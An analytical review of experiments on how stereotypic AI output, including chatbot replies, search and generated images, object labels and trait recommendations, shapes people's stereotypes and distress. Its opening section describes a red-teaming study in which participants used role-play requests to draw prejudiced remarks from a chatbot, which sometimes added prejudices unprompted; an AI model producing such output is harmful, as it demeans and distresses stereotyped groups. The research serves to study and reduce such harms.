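Most of the women in the gender study read insults about women, but the researchers did not measure how the insults made them feel. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) made distress a main concern of their study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system misbehave so that its developers can fix the fault. The 20 participants were students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans regard such people as less able than graduates of the capital's prestigious universities. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to make prejudiced statements about this group.

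Participants judged that they had succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts. Many asked the chatbot to play a sneering interviewer or a snobbish relative. The chatbot added prejudices that the participant had not supplied 17 times. For instance, when one participant asked for a parent's remarks about a private tutor, the chatbot described the tutor as shabby and lacking in confidence.

Participants completed the same questionnaires before and after the task. Distress rose by 1.08 standard deviations and negative mood by about 1.0. Stigma consciousness, how much people expect others to judge them by a stereotype, rose by 0.71. Collective self-esteem, how people regard the groups they belong to and their own place in them, fell by 0.47. Individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five people reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

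The increases in distress and negative mood are too large to be sampling error, even with 20 people. The fall in collective self-esteem is much less certain, with a p-value of 0.049 and no correction for the number of questionnaires. The study also does not establish that individual self-esteem held steady while collective self-esteem fell, a pattern Kim and colleagues interpret as possible self-protection. Their test statistic implies that individual self-esteem fell by about 0.27 standard deviations, with a margin of error of roughly 0.44 either way, so it could easily have fallen as much as collective self-esteem did.

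Without a control group, the study can't separate the effect of the chatbot's words from that of the rest of the task. Participants spent 45 minutes on work that they rated 8.4 out of 10 for effort, and many searched their memories for times when people had looked down on them. One participant never got the chatbot to say anything prejudiced, yet felt ashamed of having to present himself as inferior to try, which suggests that writing the prompts can hurt by itself.

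To isolate the effect of reading, researchers could show the same chatbot answers to people who had not written the prompts, and have another group do equally hard red-teaming on an unrelated subject. They would also need to follow up later, because Kim and colleagues took their last measurements immediately after the task. The sample limits the result too, because Kim and colleagues chose people who had already suffered from the stereotype, which probably raised the average reaction, and turned away seven applicants with signs of trauma, which probably lowered it.

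The interviews suggest a kind of harm that would be missed by asking readers whether they agree with a stereotype. Several participants took the chatbot's words as a summary of what society thinks, because it had learned from what people write. One said that "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me", and that others might hold such views without saying them aloud. A reader like this can become surer that other people believe the stereotype without believing it any more herself. The questionnaires partly support this interpretation. Participants' sense of how others see their group fell significantly and their own opinion of the group did not, but 20 people are too few to show that the two changes differ.

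### Readers who find the stereotype realistic

Other readers see nothing wrong with a biased output because it matches what they already think. Alexander, Li and colleagues found this in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), which surveyed 500 American adults, some in August and the rest in October 2026. The language model GPT-5.4 played characters of different races, gender identities and political views, and chose between two actions in everyday situations. The researchers collected situations in which characters from different groups chose differently, showed participants two at a time, and asked which should have priority in a review for AI bias.

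In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that the AI had made women seem scared, while another thought the choice "definitely fits" a woman. Reviewers who saw the same pair of cases agreed on which mattered more only 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Although the instructions made clear that the choices came from simulations, 24 people treated them as evidence about what the real groups are like, in 45 written explanations. Participants then tended to ask whether the difference seemed believable, and in 28 explanations they set a case aside as realistic. In 13 explanations, people defended the AI's choices by stating a stereotype, such as that men are more "handsoff" with children. In nine others, people objected because the choices went against a stereotype.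 For example, when male characters called caregivers more often than female ones did, one participant replied that women are surely more attentive to children's needs.

These 22 explanations are about 5% of the 451 that Alexander and colleagues analysed, and they come from at most 15 of 88 people. They show that the reaction exists, but not how common it is. The true share could be higher, since people may think of a stereotype without writing it down. The researchers did not measure anyone's associations before or after, so the study concerns how existing stereotypes affect people's judgement of an output, not how reading an output changes their stereotypes.

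On the accepted-claim account, an output changes people only if they find it credible. If readers judge credibility by the stereotypes they already hold, they will readily accept stereotypic output and see counter-stereotypic output as a mistake. This may be why the participants in Kiritchenko and colleagues' study who agreed most with stereotypes about women had the lowest opinion of the replies. A reply saying that women are just as assertive as men would seem wrong to someone who expects women to be timid.

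## Experiments that test implicit bias after search results and generated images

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) predicted that pictures would spread gender stereotypes more than text does, because pictures contain more information about gender and people tend to remember them better. For example, the sentence "The doctor administered the test" leaves the doctor's gender open, whereas a photograph of a doctor nearly always shows it.

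The prediction about content is well supported. The researchers collected the top 100 Google images for thousands of occupations and social roles, and compared 2,986 of these categories with the gender associations in Google News text. On a scale from −1 (only women) to 1 (only men), the pictures averaged 0.14 and the text 0.03. For the 685 occupations they could match with official US figures, the pictures averaged 0.15 and the actual workforce 0.08. They ran an experiment to test whether pictures also have a stronger effect on viewers.

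### Looking up occupations in pictures or in words

The participants came from Prolific and matched the US population in sex, age and ethnicity. Those in two of the groups each looked up 22 occupations drawn at random from a list of 54 in science, technology and the arts, such as astrophysicist, harpist and bookkeeper. One group searched Google Images and uploaded a picture for each occupation, and the other searched Google News and uploaded a written description. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars.

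After each upload, participants rated which gender they most associated with an occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male). They then took an IAT that paired men and women with science or the liberal arts. The session lasted about 35 minutes, and 423 people in these three groups completed it. Participants in all three groups linked men with science on average.

| Comparison | Difference in D-score | P-value |
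|---|---|---|
| Pictures against control | 0.11 | 0.005 |
| Text against control | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Pictures against text | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The difference between the picture group and the control group is the best evidence so far that looking at stereotypic output can strengthen an implicit association. If the scores had the usual standard deviation of about 0.40, the difference is about 0.28 standard deviations, and it remains significant after correction for three comparisons. However, Guilbeault and colleagues call their implicit results only suggestive, because the implicit scores were less stable than the stated ratings across their two preregistered studies. The earlier study had no control group, so nobody has yet repeated this comparison.

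Only the picture group differed significantly from the control group, but the text group's average was about halfway between the other two, and the difference between the picture and text groups was not significant. These results therefore don't establish that pictures strengthen the association more than text does.

The equivalence tests could rule out a difference of 0.13 or more between text and control, but nothing smaller. Pictures raised scores by 0.11, so text could have raised them by just as much. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.05 between pictures and text would take about 1,000 people per group, and this experiment had about 135.

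The pictures that participants uploaded were far more gendered than the texts, because a news article can describe a geneticist's work without using "he" or "she". The picture group therefore saw more gender information as well as more pictures, so even a significant difference between the groups would not show that a picture has more effect than a sentence with the same content.

In their stated ratings, people who had uploaded a gendered picture associated the occupation with a gender more strongly (0.41) than people who had uploaded a gendered text about the same occupation (0.35). But participants chose what to upload, and someone who picks a text that calls a geneticist "he" may already think of geneticists as men. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign people to read a profile of a geneticist called Maria or to see her photograph, show both groups the same proportion of women, and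 then give everyone the IAT.

### What the choice between text and pictures changes

The stated ratings are a clearer guide for designers than the IAT. The picture group's ratings were 0.06 further from neutral than those of either other group, while the text and control groups differed by only 0.001. People who read about models rated the occupation −0.32 on average, and people who looked at pictures of models rated it −0.62. A search engine or chatbot that answers a question about an occupation in neutral words, without photographs, will therefore probably barely change people's idea of who does the job.

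These ratings measure the associations people report, not whether they agree with a stereotype. The result also depends on what Google Images returned in March 2022. The study did not test pictures with an even mix of men and women.

The rating task may also have affected IAT scores. Everyone rated 22 occupations by gender before the test, and the picture group gave more gendered ratings. Repeatedly reporting a strong association could make it easier to recall a few minutes later, so the pictures may have raised IAT scores partly through the ratings.

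Participants took the IAT again three days later, and only the picture group still scored significantly higher than the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues describe this effect as enduring but do not report its size in the main paper. The treatments that Lai and colleagues tested had almost no effect after a similar interval. Effects that match the surrounding culture may fade more slowly, but one significant retest without a stated effect size is weak evidence for this.

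### Generated pictures with a controlled gender ratio

When people run their own searches, researchers can't control what they see. Sim and colleagues solved this problem in three studies with 1,881 participants in total by setting the proportion of men and women in the pictures. Participants picked prompts from a list that included six stereotypically male occupations, such as physicist and software developer, and six stereotypically female ones, such as nurse and librarian. Each prompt produced four pictures. The task didn't require participants to think about gender before they took the gender-brilliance IAT.

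The pictures came from Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. The stereotypic conditions were realistic, since at least 75% of the pictures it produced for each occupation showed the expected gender when the prompt did not specify one. The table gives the average D-scores for groups of 163 to 181 people.

| What participants saw for each occupation | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
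| No occupations, only neutral objects | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| No pictures at all | – | 0.18 | – |
| Four people of the stereotypic gender | 0.18 | – | – |
| Three of the stereotypic gender, one of the other | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| Four people of the counter-stereotypic gender | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotypic pictures did not raise scores. Both groups that saw them scored slightly lower than the neutral group, though neither difference was significant. Comparing the 328 people in these two groups with the 168 in the neutral group makes a rise of more than about 0.1 standard deviations unlikely. This null result is informative because the meta-analysis by Forscher and colleagues found an average effect of 0.21 for rehearsing an association.

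The result is a little more convincing because the groups' tasks differed in length. According to the paper, the neutral group looked at six sets of pictures and the other groups looked at eighteen. Tiring tasks can raise implicit scores, so if the longer task had any effect, it should have raised the stereotypic groups' scores.

### Three attempts to lower the scores

In Study 1, people who saw pictures that reversed the usual genders scored 0.29 standard deviations lower than those who saw neutral pictures (p = 0.009). In Study 2, the same difference was 0.13 and not significant, though the reversed-gender group also scored 0.21 standard deviations lower than people who saw no pictures, which was barely significant (p = 0.049). In Study 3, the reversed-gender group scored 0.08 standard deviations higher than the neutral group.

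Sim and colleagues do not combine the three studies, but a rough calculation from their published figures (0.29, 0.13 and −0.08) gives a plain average of about 0.11. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.11, so the average has a standard error of about 0.06, and the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.01 to 0.24. A small reduction is more likely than none, but the interval includes zero.

That interval assumes the true effect was the same in all three studies. The three results vary somewhat more than sampling error usually produces (p ≈ 0.05), and allowing for real differences between the studies widens the interval to about −0.10 to 0.32.

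The researchers suggest that timing was one such difference. Study 3 took place in February 2025, shortly after the US presidential inauguration, and they think that people exhausted by news about diversity programmes and AI may have responded less to the pictures. They did not measure exhaustion or attention to the news, so this is a guess. A simpler explanation is that the effect was always small and Study 1 overestimated it by chance.

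Sets with two women and two men had no detectable effect. People who saw them scored slightly higher than the neutral group in Studies 1 and 3, and the two results together make a reduction of more than about 0.08 standard deviations unlikely. This matters for design because showing equal numbers of men and women is an obvious way to correct a biased image generator.

### Whether the association was already too strong to grow

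Sim and colleagues attribute the lack of a rise to the strength of the existing association. But the neutral group's average in Study 1 was 0.20, only about 0.6 between-person standard deviations, which is hard to call strong.

The picture-search experiment is also evidence against a general ceiling on scores. Its control group already linked men with science, yet participants who looked up occupations in pictures scored higher still. The plausible range for that increase is about 0.04 to 0.52 standard deviations, compared with about −0.28 to 0.10 for the effect of the stereotypic generated pictures. These ranges barely overlap, so some difference between the experiments' designs probably affected the results.

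One possible explanation is how closely the pictures matched the test. Participants in the picture search looked up scientists and artists, and the IAT then measured gender associations with science and the arts. In the generator studies, the pictures showed jobs, but the test measured gender associations with intelligence. A picture of a male physicist may remind people that physicists are usually men without making them think of men as brilliant, and a picture of a female receptionist is even less relevant to the test. Another possible explanation is the gender ratings in the search task, which required participants to notice gender 22 times.

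A poor match would also help to explain the weak results for counter-stereotypic pictures. A ceiling explains only why scores did not rise, since they could still fall. Researchers could test the ceiling explanation by using an association that people don't yet have, or creating a new one in the laboratory, and seeing whether stereotypic pictures then raise scores.

### Who responded, and for how long

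The effect of the pictures seemed to depend on the viewer, but the two studies found different patterns. In Study 1, people who often used image generators had lower scores if they saw balanced or counter-stereotypic pictures. This pattern was not significant in Study 2, where counter-stereotypic pictures seemed to have more effect on older people. Study 1 had shown no sign of a difference by age (p = 0.80). Kiritchenko and colleagues' uncertain result for older readers was in the same direction as Study 2's, so age is worth testing again.

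In Study 2, women scored 0.06 after counter-stereotypic pictures and 0.17 after neutral ones, while men's scores hardly differed between the two. The gender difference in response narrowly missed significance (p = 0.061), and Study 1 had found no such difference.

About ten weeks after Study 1, some of the participants retook the IAT without seeing more pictures. The paper reports the results in its appendix. Even if everyone had come back, the groups would have been large enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 or more, the size of the original effect. The retest could therefore have detected an unusually persistent effect, but it could not have shown that a smaller one had disappeared.

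In both of the first two studies, people who used image generators more often tended to hold more sexist views. In Study 2, frequency of use correlated at .19 with the belief that brilliance is a male trait, .21 with hostile sexism and .13 with benevolent sexism (views that flatter women while limiting them). These correlations are weak, and the strongest accounts for less than 5% of the variation between people. Men also agreed with the brilliance stereotype more than women did in Study 1, so if men use generators more often, some of the correlation would reflect gender alone. Sim and colleagues call for studies that follow users over time.

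### Judgements about who does a job

The effects of generated and searched pictures are more visible when researchers ask people directly who does a job. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) used Stable Diffusion to make portraits of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men. In each of 100 trials, participants first saw six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at the generated portraits, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the choices. A separate group saw fractals (abstract patterns) instead of the portraits.

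The group that saw the portraits chose White men 32.4% of the time before seeing them and 38.2% after. The fractal group's rate went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The shifts differed by about 7 percentage points, or 0.46 standard deviations, with an interval of 1 to 13 points. The two groups totaled 100 people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but a follow-up with a slightly different task found the same pattern.

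The fractal group controls for practice, but the design controls less well for participants guessing the study's purpose. Participants answered a question about financial managers, saw portraits labelled as financial managers, almost all of White men, and then answered the same question again. Some may have changed their answers because they thought the researcher expected it, and others because they took the portraits as evidence. The second reaction would be learning of the kind that the accepted-claim account describes, although the portraits were misleading, since women hold more than half of these jobs in the United States. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the shift lasted.

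Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, minimized prior knowledge by using jobs that few Americans have heard of: chandler, draper, lapidary and peruker (wig maker). In one experiment, 130 people guessed whether someone in each job was more likely to be a man or a woman, saw what looked like a page of Google image results, and guessed again. For some jobs, 90% of the people in the results were men, and for others half were. The researchers took these ratios from real searches for "person" in different countries. Across 52 countries, the share of men in the real results was higher where gender inequality was greater.

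Before seeing any pictures, most people guessed that the workers were men. After the balanced results, 58% of guesses were "woman", compared with 31% after the 90% male results. The mostly male results left the original guesses unchanged, which resembles the asymmetry in the generator studies. But in a second experiment with 137 people, results that were 90% male did make guesses more male, while results that were 70% female made them more female. A ceiling effect therefore can't fully explain the asymmetry here either.

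Participants also chose between a male and a female applicant for each job, and they chose women more often after balanced results than after mostly male ones. The study is one of the few in this area to measure stereotype application. Vlasceanu and Amodio estimate that about two-thirds of the effect on hiring came through the change in who people thought typically did the job. This estimate is less certain than the effect because the researchers manipulated the pictures but not people's idea of a typical worker. Participants also gave the two answers one after the other, so some may have wanted to be consistent. The calculation also treats 520 answers from 130 people as independent.

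An effect is easiest to show with unfamiliar jobs. A person who knows nothing about perukers has good reason to learn from a page of search results, and nobody can say from general knowledge that the page is wrong. People have less to learn about familiar jobs. According to *Representativeness and face-ism*, a paper on gender bias in image search, Kay found in 2015 that search results shifted people's estimates of the gender mix in occupations by about 7%. The paper also cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to notice when image results are biased. This fits the reactions Alexander and colleagues recorded, in which some people dismissed a biased output as realistic.

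### Estimates of how common a trait is

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, asked for percentages. In each of four preregistered experiments, participants looked at six generated faces and then answered one question:

- what percentage of US chefs, dietitians or journalists are White
- what percentage of US accountants, mathematicians or tailors are men
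- what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards
- what percentage of Middle Eastern women cover their heads

Some participants saw uniform sets, such as six male accountants or six bearded men, and others saw varied sets. Another 135 people answered each question without seeing any pictures.

Compared with no pictures, varied sets lowered estimates on all four questions, and uniform sets raised them on three. On the fourth, about White workers, six White faces made no significant difference. Telling people that an artist, rather than an AI system, had made the pictures also made no significant difference.

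The experiments show that seeing six pictures can change the estimate someone gives moments later, but not whether the new estimate is more accurate. AlDahoul and colleagues treat a lower estimate as a reduction in bias, but if 60% of accountants are men, someone whose estimate falls from 60% to 50% has become less accurate. The procedure also drew attention to the relevant features, because participants noted each worker's perceived race and gender, or each man's facial hair, before giving the estimate. Many could easily have guessed what the question was about, whereas someone scrolling past the same pictures might pay no attention to these features.

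Age is a useful test because beliefs about it can be checked against official figures. US census data show no systematic difference in age between working men and women, but online pictures show women as younger. In Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, 459 Americans completed a task much like the earlier picture search. One group searched Google for pictures of occupations, uploaded one for each, and estimated the average age of people in that occupation. The control group searched for pictures of unrelated things before making their estimates.

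People who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated the occupation's average age as 5.46 years lower than people who uploaded a picture of a man for the same occupation. Participants chose their own pictures, so this difference does not measure the effect of seeing a woman instead of a man. The control group, which had not looked at any pictures of workers, provides a better comparison. Its members gave estimates 2.15 years lower for occupations that they thought of as female. Searching for pictures widened that gap by 0.84 years (p = 0.007).

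According to the paper's abstract, the picture search also amplified age-related gender bias in hiring preferences. The main text supports this mostly with a correlation. The more an occupation was associated with men, the older the control group thought an ideal recruit should be. But the control group had not seen the pictures of workers, so its answers can't show that pictures changed anyone's preferences. The result does show that the stereotype is relevant to hiring, whether or not a search engine strengthens it.

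### Choosing the gender ratio of output

The studies differ on which gender ratio would help because they measure different things. When people estimate the gender ratio in a job or guess who does it, their answers tend to move towards the ratio they have just seen, and a balanced set of pictures can be enough to shift them. Balanced sets had no detectable effect on IAT scores, and even sets that completely reversed the usual genders lowered scores by only about a tenth of a standard deviation on average. A company that changes its image generator so that half the engineers in its pictures are women could reasonably expect users to change their estimates of how many engineers are women, but it has little reason to expect their implicit associations to change after one session.

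Users also have views about the ratio. In Study 3, Sim and colleagues asked participants to choose one policy for pictures of people in different professions.

| Policy | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Match the real proportions of women and men | 44% |
| Show equal numbers | 32.4% |
| It doesn't matter | 18.3% |
| Show more women than men, if this helps to reduce inequality | 4% |
| Exaggerate the real differences | 1.3% |

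Sim and colleagues conclude that fewer than 5% of people prefer counter-stereotypic output. However, the option that participants rejected described more women than men across professions, whereas the counter-stereotypic pictures in the experiments showed women as physicists and men as nurses. Some people might accept counter-stereotypic output for both women and men but object to a rule that always favours women.

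What people have just seen may influence which policy they choose. Women who had seen only neutral objects mostly chose real proportions, while women who had seen balanced or counter-stereotypic pictures mostly chose equal numbers. Men preferred real proportions whatever they had seen. Separate ratings of how acceptable each policy was did not differ significantly between the groups, so the difference among women appeared only when they had to choose one policy.

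The most popular policy would still change what generators produce. Women are 20.3% of software developers in the United States, but the labelling software classified only 2% of the developers that Stable Diffusion XL generated as women. AlDahoul and colleagues built a version of the same generator that lets the user set the target proportions. It contains twelve sets of adjustments, one for each combination of six racial groups and two genders, and picks among them at random in the chosen proportions.

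An image generator that matches real proportions on average can still show many users a set that doesn't. If a fifth of generated developers were women and each picture were generated independently, about 40% of sets of four would contain no women (0.8⁴). A designer could make this less likely by showing more pictures at once, or by choosing each set as a whole so that its proportions are as close as possible to the real ones.

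## Experiments with machine labels and recommendations about people

Unlike a set of generated pictures, a label or recommendation concerns a particular person. A phone's photo search that returns a picture of a woman for "oven" has mislabeled that picture, and hiring software that recommends Gary O'Brien over Jamal Washington gives the recruiter advice about two individuals. In experiments, people have readily followed such advice, but their beliefs about the groups concerned have hardly changed.

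### Which wrong labels people see as stereotypes

Object-recognition programs list the things in a photograph, which lets people search their pictures by typing a word. The programs' mistakes sometimes vary with the gender of the person shown. One program too often listed knives, forks and spoons in photographs of women, and keyboards and computer mice in photographs of men. The researchers who discovered this used their own judgement to classify all of these errors as stereotypes.

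Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed*, asked 80 Americans, half of them men and half women, whether each of the 80 objects in COCO had a stereotypical association with men, women or neither. COCO is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers often use to train and test image-recognition programs. Only 13 objects had a stereotypical association according to more than half of the participants, including handbags and wine glasses with women, and ties and trucks with men. Nobody reported a stereotype for 18 others, including the keyboard.

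The proportion of objects in which most participants saw a stereotype depends on the collection. It was 16% in COCO and about 42% (249 of 600) in a larger set that 120 new participants judged.

People also disagreed about why an object was stereotypical. The most common reason (45%) was observation, for example that women often carry handbags. Another 22% mentioned a role, such as the expectation that women do the cooking. When participants explained why a stereotype was harmful, they most often said that it discourages people from doing something, as when others look down on a man who makes dinner. Two people can therefore be bothered by the same mistaken "oven" label for different reasons, and many people won't be bothered by it at all.

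### Unchanged beliefs and hurt feelings

Wang, Bai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Pragmatic harm is a measurable change in people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the stereotyped group. Experiential harm is the bad feeling people report in response to the error.

To look for pragmatic harm, they randomly assigned 600 people to one of three versions of a photo search. Participants imagined the pictures came from their own phone and looked for one they had taken of somebody with a particular object. In the stereotype-reinforcing version, the results for "oven" included women with no oven in the picture. In the stereotype-violating version, the wrong results showed men. The neutral version had errors unrelated to gender stereotypes, such as women wrongly returned for "bowl". All of these errors were made by a trained model.

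Afterwards, participants estimated whether men or women use ovens more and which tend to be homemakers. They rated women's warmth and competence, said how much respect, pity, disgust and envy they felt towards women, and answered questions about benevolent sexism. They also tagged and captioned some pictures, a task companies often pay online participants to do. One picture showed a person with an oven and a bowl, so the researchers could check whether participants were more likely to tag the oven when the person looked like a woman.

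None of the predicted differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With about 200 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations on a single measure, and a strict correction for all 11 measures would raise that to about 0.37. Stated opinions usually move by less than either figure, as the meta-analysis by Forscher and colleagues showed. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect of one search page but provides little evidence about a small one. Wang, Bai and colleagues similarly expect any pragmatic harm to build up over years, from many sources.

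The paper also describes participants' beliefs as stable before and after the exposure, but participants answered the questions only once, so the finding is that the three groups gave similar answers. None of the measures was implicit, so the experiment could not detect a change in stereotype activation alone.

In one survey, 100 other participants each rated how personally harmful several errors were, from 0 to 9. A later survey of 300 people used 60 objects from the larger collection and asked about specific feelings, such as being upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed. The table shows how many points higher people rated errors that reinforced a stereotype.

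| Comparison | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Against neutral errors, 100 people | 1.06 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Against neutral errors, 300 people | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Against stereotype-violating errors, 100 people | 0.73 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Against stereotype-violating errors, 300 people | 0.25 | −0.34 |

Women were consistently most upset by errors that reinforced a stereotype. Men in the larger survey were most upset by errors that violated one, seemingly because of clothing and cosmetics. Wang, Bai and colleagues marked 13 of the 40 stereotypical objects as wearable, such as lipstick and football helmets. With these objects, violating errors became more upsetting relative to reinforcing errors, by 0.94 points among men and 0.69 among women. Men were more upset when a program wrongly found lipstick on a man than when it wrongly found lipstick on a woman.

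This is a problem for designers who want to remove whichever errors upset people most. Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest that some men's reactions come from anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and that developers should give such reactions less weight. This explanation is a guess, because they measured neither attitude and thought of the comparison after planning the study. But their general point doesn't depend on it. Someone has to decide whose discomfort counts, because a change that reduces one kind of error will usually affect the other.

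The ratings show that people find these errors objectionable when asked to judge several kinds in a row. They are weaker evidence of how people feel when they encounter one in passing. The 600 people who came across the errors during the photo search did not give these ratings, and a woman looking for a picture of a friend's new oven may just scroll past the mistakes. The Korean students who drew prejudiced remarks from a chatbot were much more distressed, but that stereotype had already hurt them.

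### Choosing traits for strangers with an AI's help

In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) studied advice that directly describes a person's character, whereas a wrong object label only hints at it. They ran four experiments with 782 people in total, all using the same basic task.

Participants looked at photographs of unfamiliar young White men and women and picked the traits that fitted their first impression. They judged 24 faces alone, then 24 new faces with recommendations that the researchers said came from an AI system that inferred character from photographs. The system did not exist, and the researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance so they could control exactly how stereotypic the advice was.

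They measured stereotyping with a gender-association score. In earlier work, raters had rated each of 48 traits on a five-point scale from 1 (strongly associated with the female stereotype) to 5 (strongly associated with the male stereotype), and a trait's score is its average rating. A participant's bias is the average score of the traits they chose for men minus the average for the traits they chose for women. Zero means that the participant described men and women in equally masculine terms, and a negative number means that they described women in more masculine terms than men.

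In the first two experiments, participants saw six traits under each face (two typically male, two typically female and two neutral) and chose two. In the second half of the task, the "AI" highlighted two of the six. For some participants, it always highlighted traits that matched the stereotype (the reinforcing condition). For others, it always highlighted male-typical traits for women and female-typical traits for men (the challenging condition). The first experiment also had milder versions of both conditions, in which one of the two highlighted traits was neutral.

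Without advice, every group chose somewhat stereotypic traits. Reinforcing advice increased this bias, and challenging advice reversed it, so that participants described the women in more masculine terms than the men. These effects were very large, and in the second experiment, a replication with 191 people, the two advice groups were 2.59 standard deviations apart.

### How much of the suggested bias people took up

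Allan and colleagues then asked what share of the bias in the advice passed into people's choices. If the highlighted traits average 4.0 for men and 2.0 for women, the advice has a bias of 2.0. A participant whose chosen traits average 3.4 for men and 2.6 for women has a bias of 0.8, so her share is 0.8 divided by 2.0, or 0.40.

| Experiment | Form of the advice | Share taken up, reinforcing | Share taken up, challenging | P-value |
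|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (203 people) | Two highlighted traits | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.03 or less |
| 2 (191 people) | Two highlighted traits | 0.46 | 0.29 | Below 0.001 |
| 3 (192 people) | Description that mostly uses the exact traits | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 4 (196 people) | Freely worded description | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

Allan and colleagues conclude that advice against a stereotype has less influence than advice in its favour. This is hard to tell from the share they calculate, because they do not subtract the bias that people had shown when working alone.

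Suppose that everyone starts with a bias of 0.2 and that either kind of advice moves them by exactly 0.6. In the reinforcing group, bias rises to 0.8. The advice contained a bias of 2.0, so the share is 0.40. In the challenging group, bias falls to −0.4. The advice contained a bias of −2.0, so the share is 0.20. One share is twice the other even though both kinds of advice were equally persuasive, and these invented figures are close to those in the first experiment. People who ignored the advice completely would have a positive share in the reinforcing group and a negative share in the challenging group.

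The researchers also counted how often people chose the recommended traits. For women's faces, it made no difference whether the advice matched the stereotype. For men's faces, people followed challenging advice less often than reinforcing advice in all four experiments. Allan and colleagues think that stereotypes of men are more robust because campaigns for equality have spent decades challenging stereotypes of women. That is plausible, but the count, like the share, includes traits that people would have picked without any advice. Comparing each person's choices with their own choices in the first half would settle the question, and Allan and colleagues have published the data needed.

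An older study also suggested that people resist advice that goes against gender stereotypes. In *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a program on the Facebook likes of 16,619 users to recommend college majors based on people's interests. One version learned from users of the participant's own gender and, for example, recommended computer science only to men. For the other version, they removed the average difference between male and female users, and it recommended computer science to women and men about equally often.

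Researchers randomly assigned nearly all of 202 students to either a stereotypic or a debiased version and asked whether they would consider each of three recommended majors. A "yes" counted as 1, "I don't know" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The average score was 0.372 for the stereotypic version and 0.279 for the debiased version. Students were also less likely to consider a major that they thought the other gender dominated (0.23) than one they thought their own gender dominated (0.364).

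The study became an early warning that removing bias from a system may not be enough if its users prefer the biased version. But 82% of the students had already settled on a major, so any recommendation was unlikely to sway them. The researchers had also adjusted the debiased version to stop favouring popular majors, so its recommendations may have appealed to fewer students for reasons unrelated to gender. No student saw both versions, so nobody expressed a preference between them.

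### Highlighted words and written descriptions

In the last two experiments by Allan and colleagues, the advice was a short description instead of two highlighted words. The researchers gave three traits to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, and had it write about 30 words on the person's character without mentioning gender or appearance. Participants now chose three traits out of nine. In the third experiment, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite the descriptions until most contained the traits word for word, while in the fourth they let it paraphrase the traits.

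The share of challenging advice that people took up rose from 0.29 with highlighted traits in the second experiment to 0.45 with descriptions in the third (p = 0.005). The rise for reinforcing advice, from 0.46 to 0.51, was not significant. Allan and colleagues conclude that natural language particularly increases uptake of advice that contradicts a stereotype.

This would matter to designers, but the comparison is between separate experiments. The people who saw highlighted traits came from a different recruitment service and were 52 on average, while those who saw descriptions were in their late thirties on average, though Allan and colleagues found no differences by age within the older sample. The number of options also changed. The first experiment used the same recruitment service as the third, and both shares were higher in the third, at 0.51 against 0.37 for reinforcing advice and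 0.45 against 0.21 for challenging advice. Descriptions may be more persuasive than highlights for both kinds of advice. To find out, researchers would need to assign people at random to one format or the other, with the same faces and options.

Allan and colleagues also call the descriptions explanations, in contrast to the "black-box" highlights, but the descriptions explain very little. GPT-3.5 had no access to the photographs, and its text restates the traits in sentences, for instance that someone seems cheerful and optimistic, without referring to anything visible in the face. The experiments therefore show how people respond to advice that sounds more fluent, but they do not test how people would respond to actual reasons.

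Some participants in the last two experiments saw descriptions based on traits with no strong link to either gender, and the effect of these neutral descriptions depended on their wording. In the third experiment, participants' bias was no longer distinguishable from zero, though with 63 people a small bias could easily remain. In the fourth, they were still significantly biased. The neutral descriptions in the fourth experiment used an average of 1.7 of their three traits word for word, compared with 2.3 in the third, and participants chose neutral traits less often. The most likely reason is that people were matching words in the description to words on the buttons. If so, a hiring tool that describes candidates neutrally may do little to change a recruiter's ratings when the rating form uses different words.

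### Advice that stays on the screen

The highlights and descriptions remained visible until participants confirmed their choice. Participants who agreed with them may have believed that the system could read character from a face. They may also have wanted to finish quickly, noticed the highlighted words first, or assumed that the researchers wanted them to use the advice. Allan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't address why participants followed the advice.

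None of these reasons requires her to change how she thinks about men and women. Someone who accepts an AI system's claim that a particular woman is "assertive" has formed a belief, true or false, about that woman, and can still expect the next woman they meet to be timid. The advice changed how people applied stereotypes for as long as they had it to follow.

The experiments would have needed a third stage to test for more than this. After the advised choices, participants could have judged another 24 faces without advice. If the reinforcing group still chose more stereotypic traits than the challenging group, the advice would have influenced their later choices, and an IAT then could show whether implicit associations had also changed. Repeating these measures a few days later would test whether the change lasted.

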